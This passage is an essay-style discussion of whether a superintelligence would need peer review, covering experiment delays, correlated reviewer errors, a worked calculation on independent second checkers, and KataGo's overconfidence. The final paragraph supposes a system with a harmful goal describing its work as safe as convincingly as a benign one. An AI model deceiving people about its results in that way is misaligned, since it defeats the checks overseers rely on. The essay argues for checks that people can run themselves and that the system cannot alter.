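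How long an experiment takes depends on its subject. Cao and Yang point out that testing a biological hypothesis may take months, and that a new material may need stress tests and larger-scale production before anyone knows its value. In such cases, everyone may agree on what would count as success and only have to wait for the result. A superintelligence could run many experiments at once and choose more informative ones. It might also find a quicker substitute, such as heating a material to make it age faster, but it would have to check that the substitute predicts the real result. Much AI research avoids such waits because its experiments run on computers.

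### Would it need peer review at all?

A superintelligence arguably would need no peer review. It could reread its work more carefully than any referee, have a machine check its proofs and test everything else by experiment. If it were epistemically efficient, nobody could predict which way its estimates were wrong, so comments from people wouldn't improve them on average.

The point about efficiency is a good reason not to have human referees correct such a system's estimates. But it doesn't rule out a reviewer that is as capable as the system and built differently, which might find errors that no person could. Somebody would also have to establish that the system was efficient, and its confidence would be poor evidence of this, since KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% in games it was about to lose. In the Yang–Mills review, the experts who found the test theorem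 too weak had not produced the proof themselves, so reviewers can improve work that goes beyond what they have achieved.

On the opposite view, a superintelligence would need some equivalent of peer review, because no reasoner can list the assumptions it has never noticed. The studies of correlated errors support this and suggest that review by its own copies wouldn't be enough. But the need is much weaker where a proof checker or a quick experiment would expose a mistake. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength without anyone reviewing its moves. The need is greatest for decisions that those checks don't cover, such as which definitions to use, which research direction to pursue and what to count as an improvement.

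A superintelligence could replace peer review by training reviewers on different material, starting each of them in a fresh session and rewarding them for finding faults. It could also train programs to search for its weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The main difficulty is that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so a reviewer different enough to catch them may have to be less accurate.

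A less accurate second checker can still catch more of the main checker's mistakes if its own mistakes are independent. Suppose the main checker accepts 10% of false claims. By the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, adding a second checker that accepts only 5%, but whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.36 with the main checker's, leaves 2.9% of false claims undetected. An independent second checker that accepts 20% leaves only 2.0%. A superintelligence might therefore benefit from keeping some weaker reviewers, perhaps including people, as long as their mistakes were unrelated to its own.

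Even if the system gained nothing from reviews, people would have reason to want them, because peer review also certifies results to those who can't judge them. For a superintelligence's work, that would be nearly everyone. A system with a harmful goal could describe its work as safe just as convincingly as a system with a good one. People would need at least some checks that they could run themselves and that the system couldn't alter before they relied on its results.
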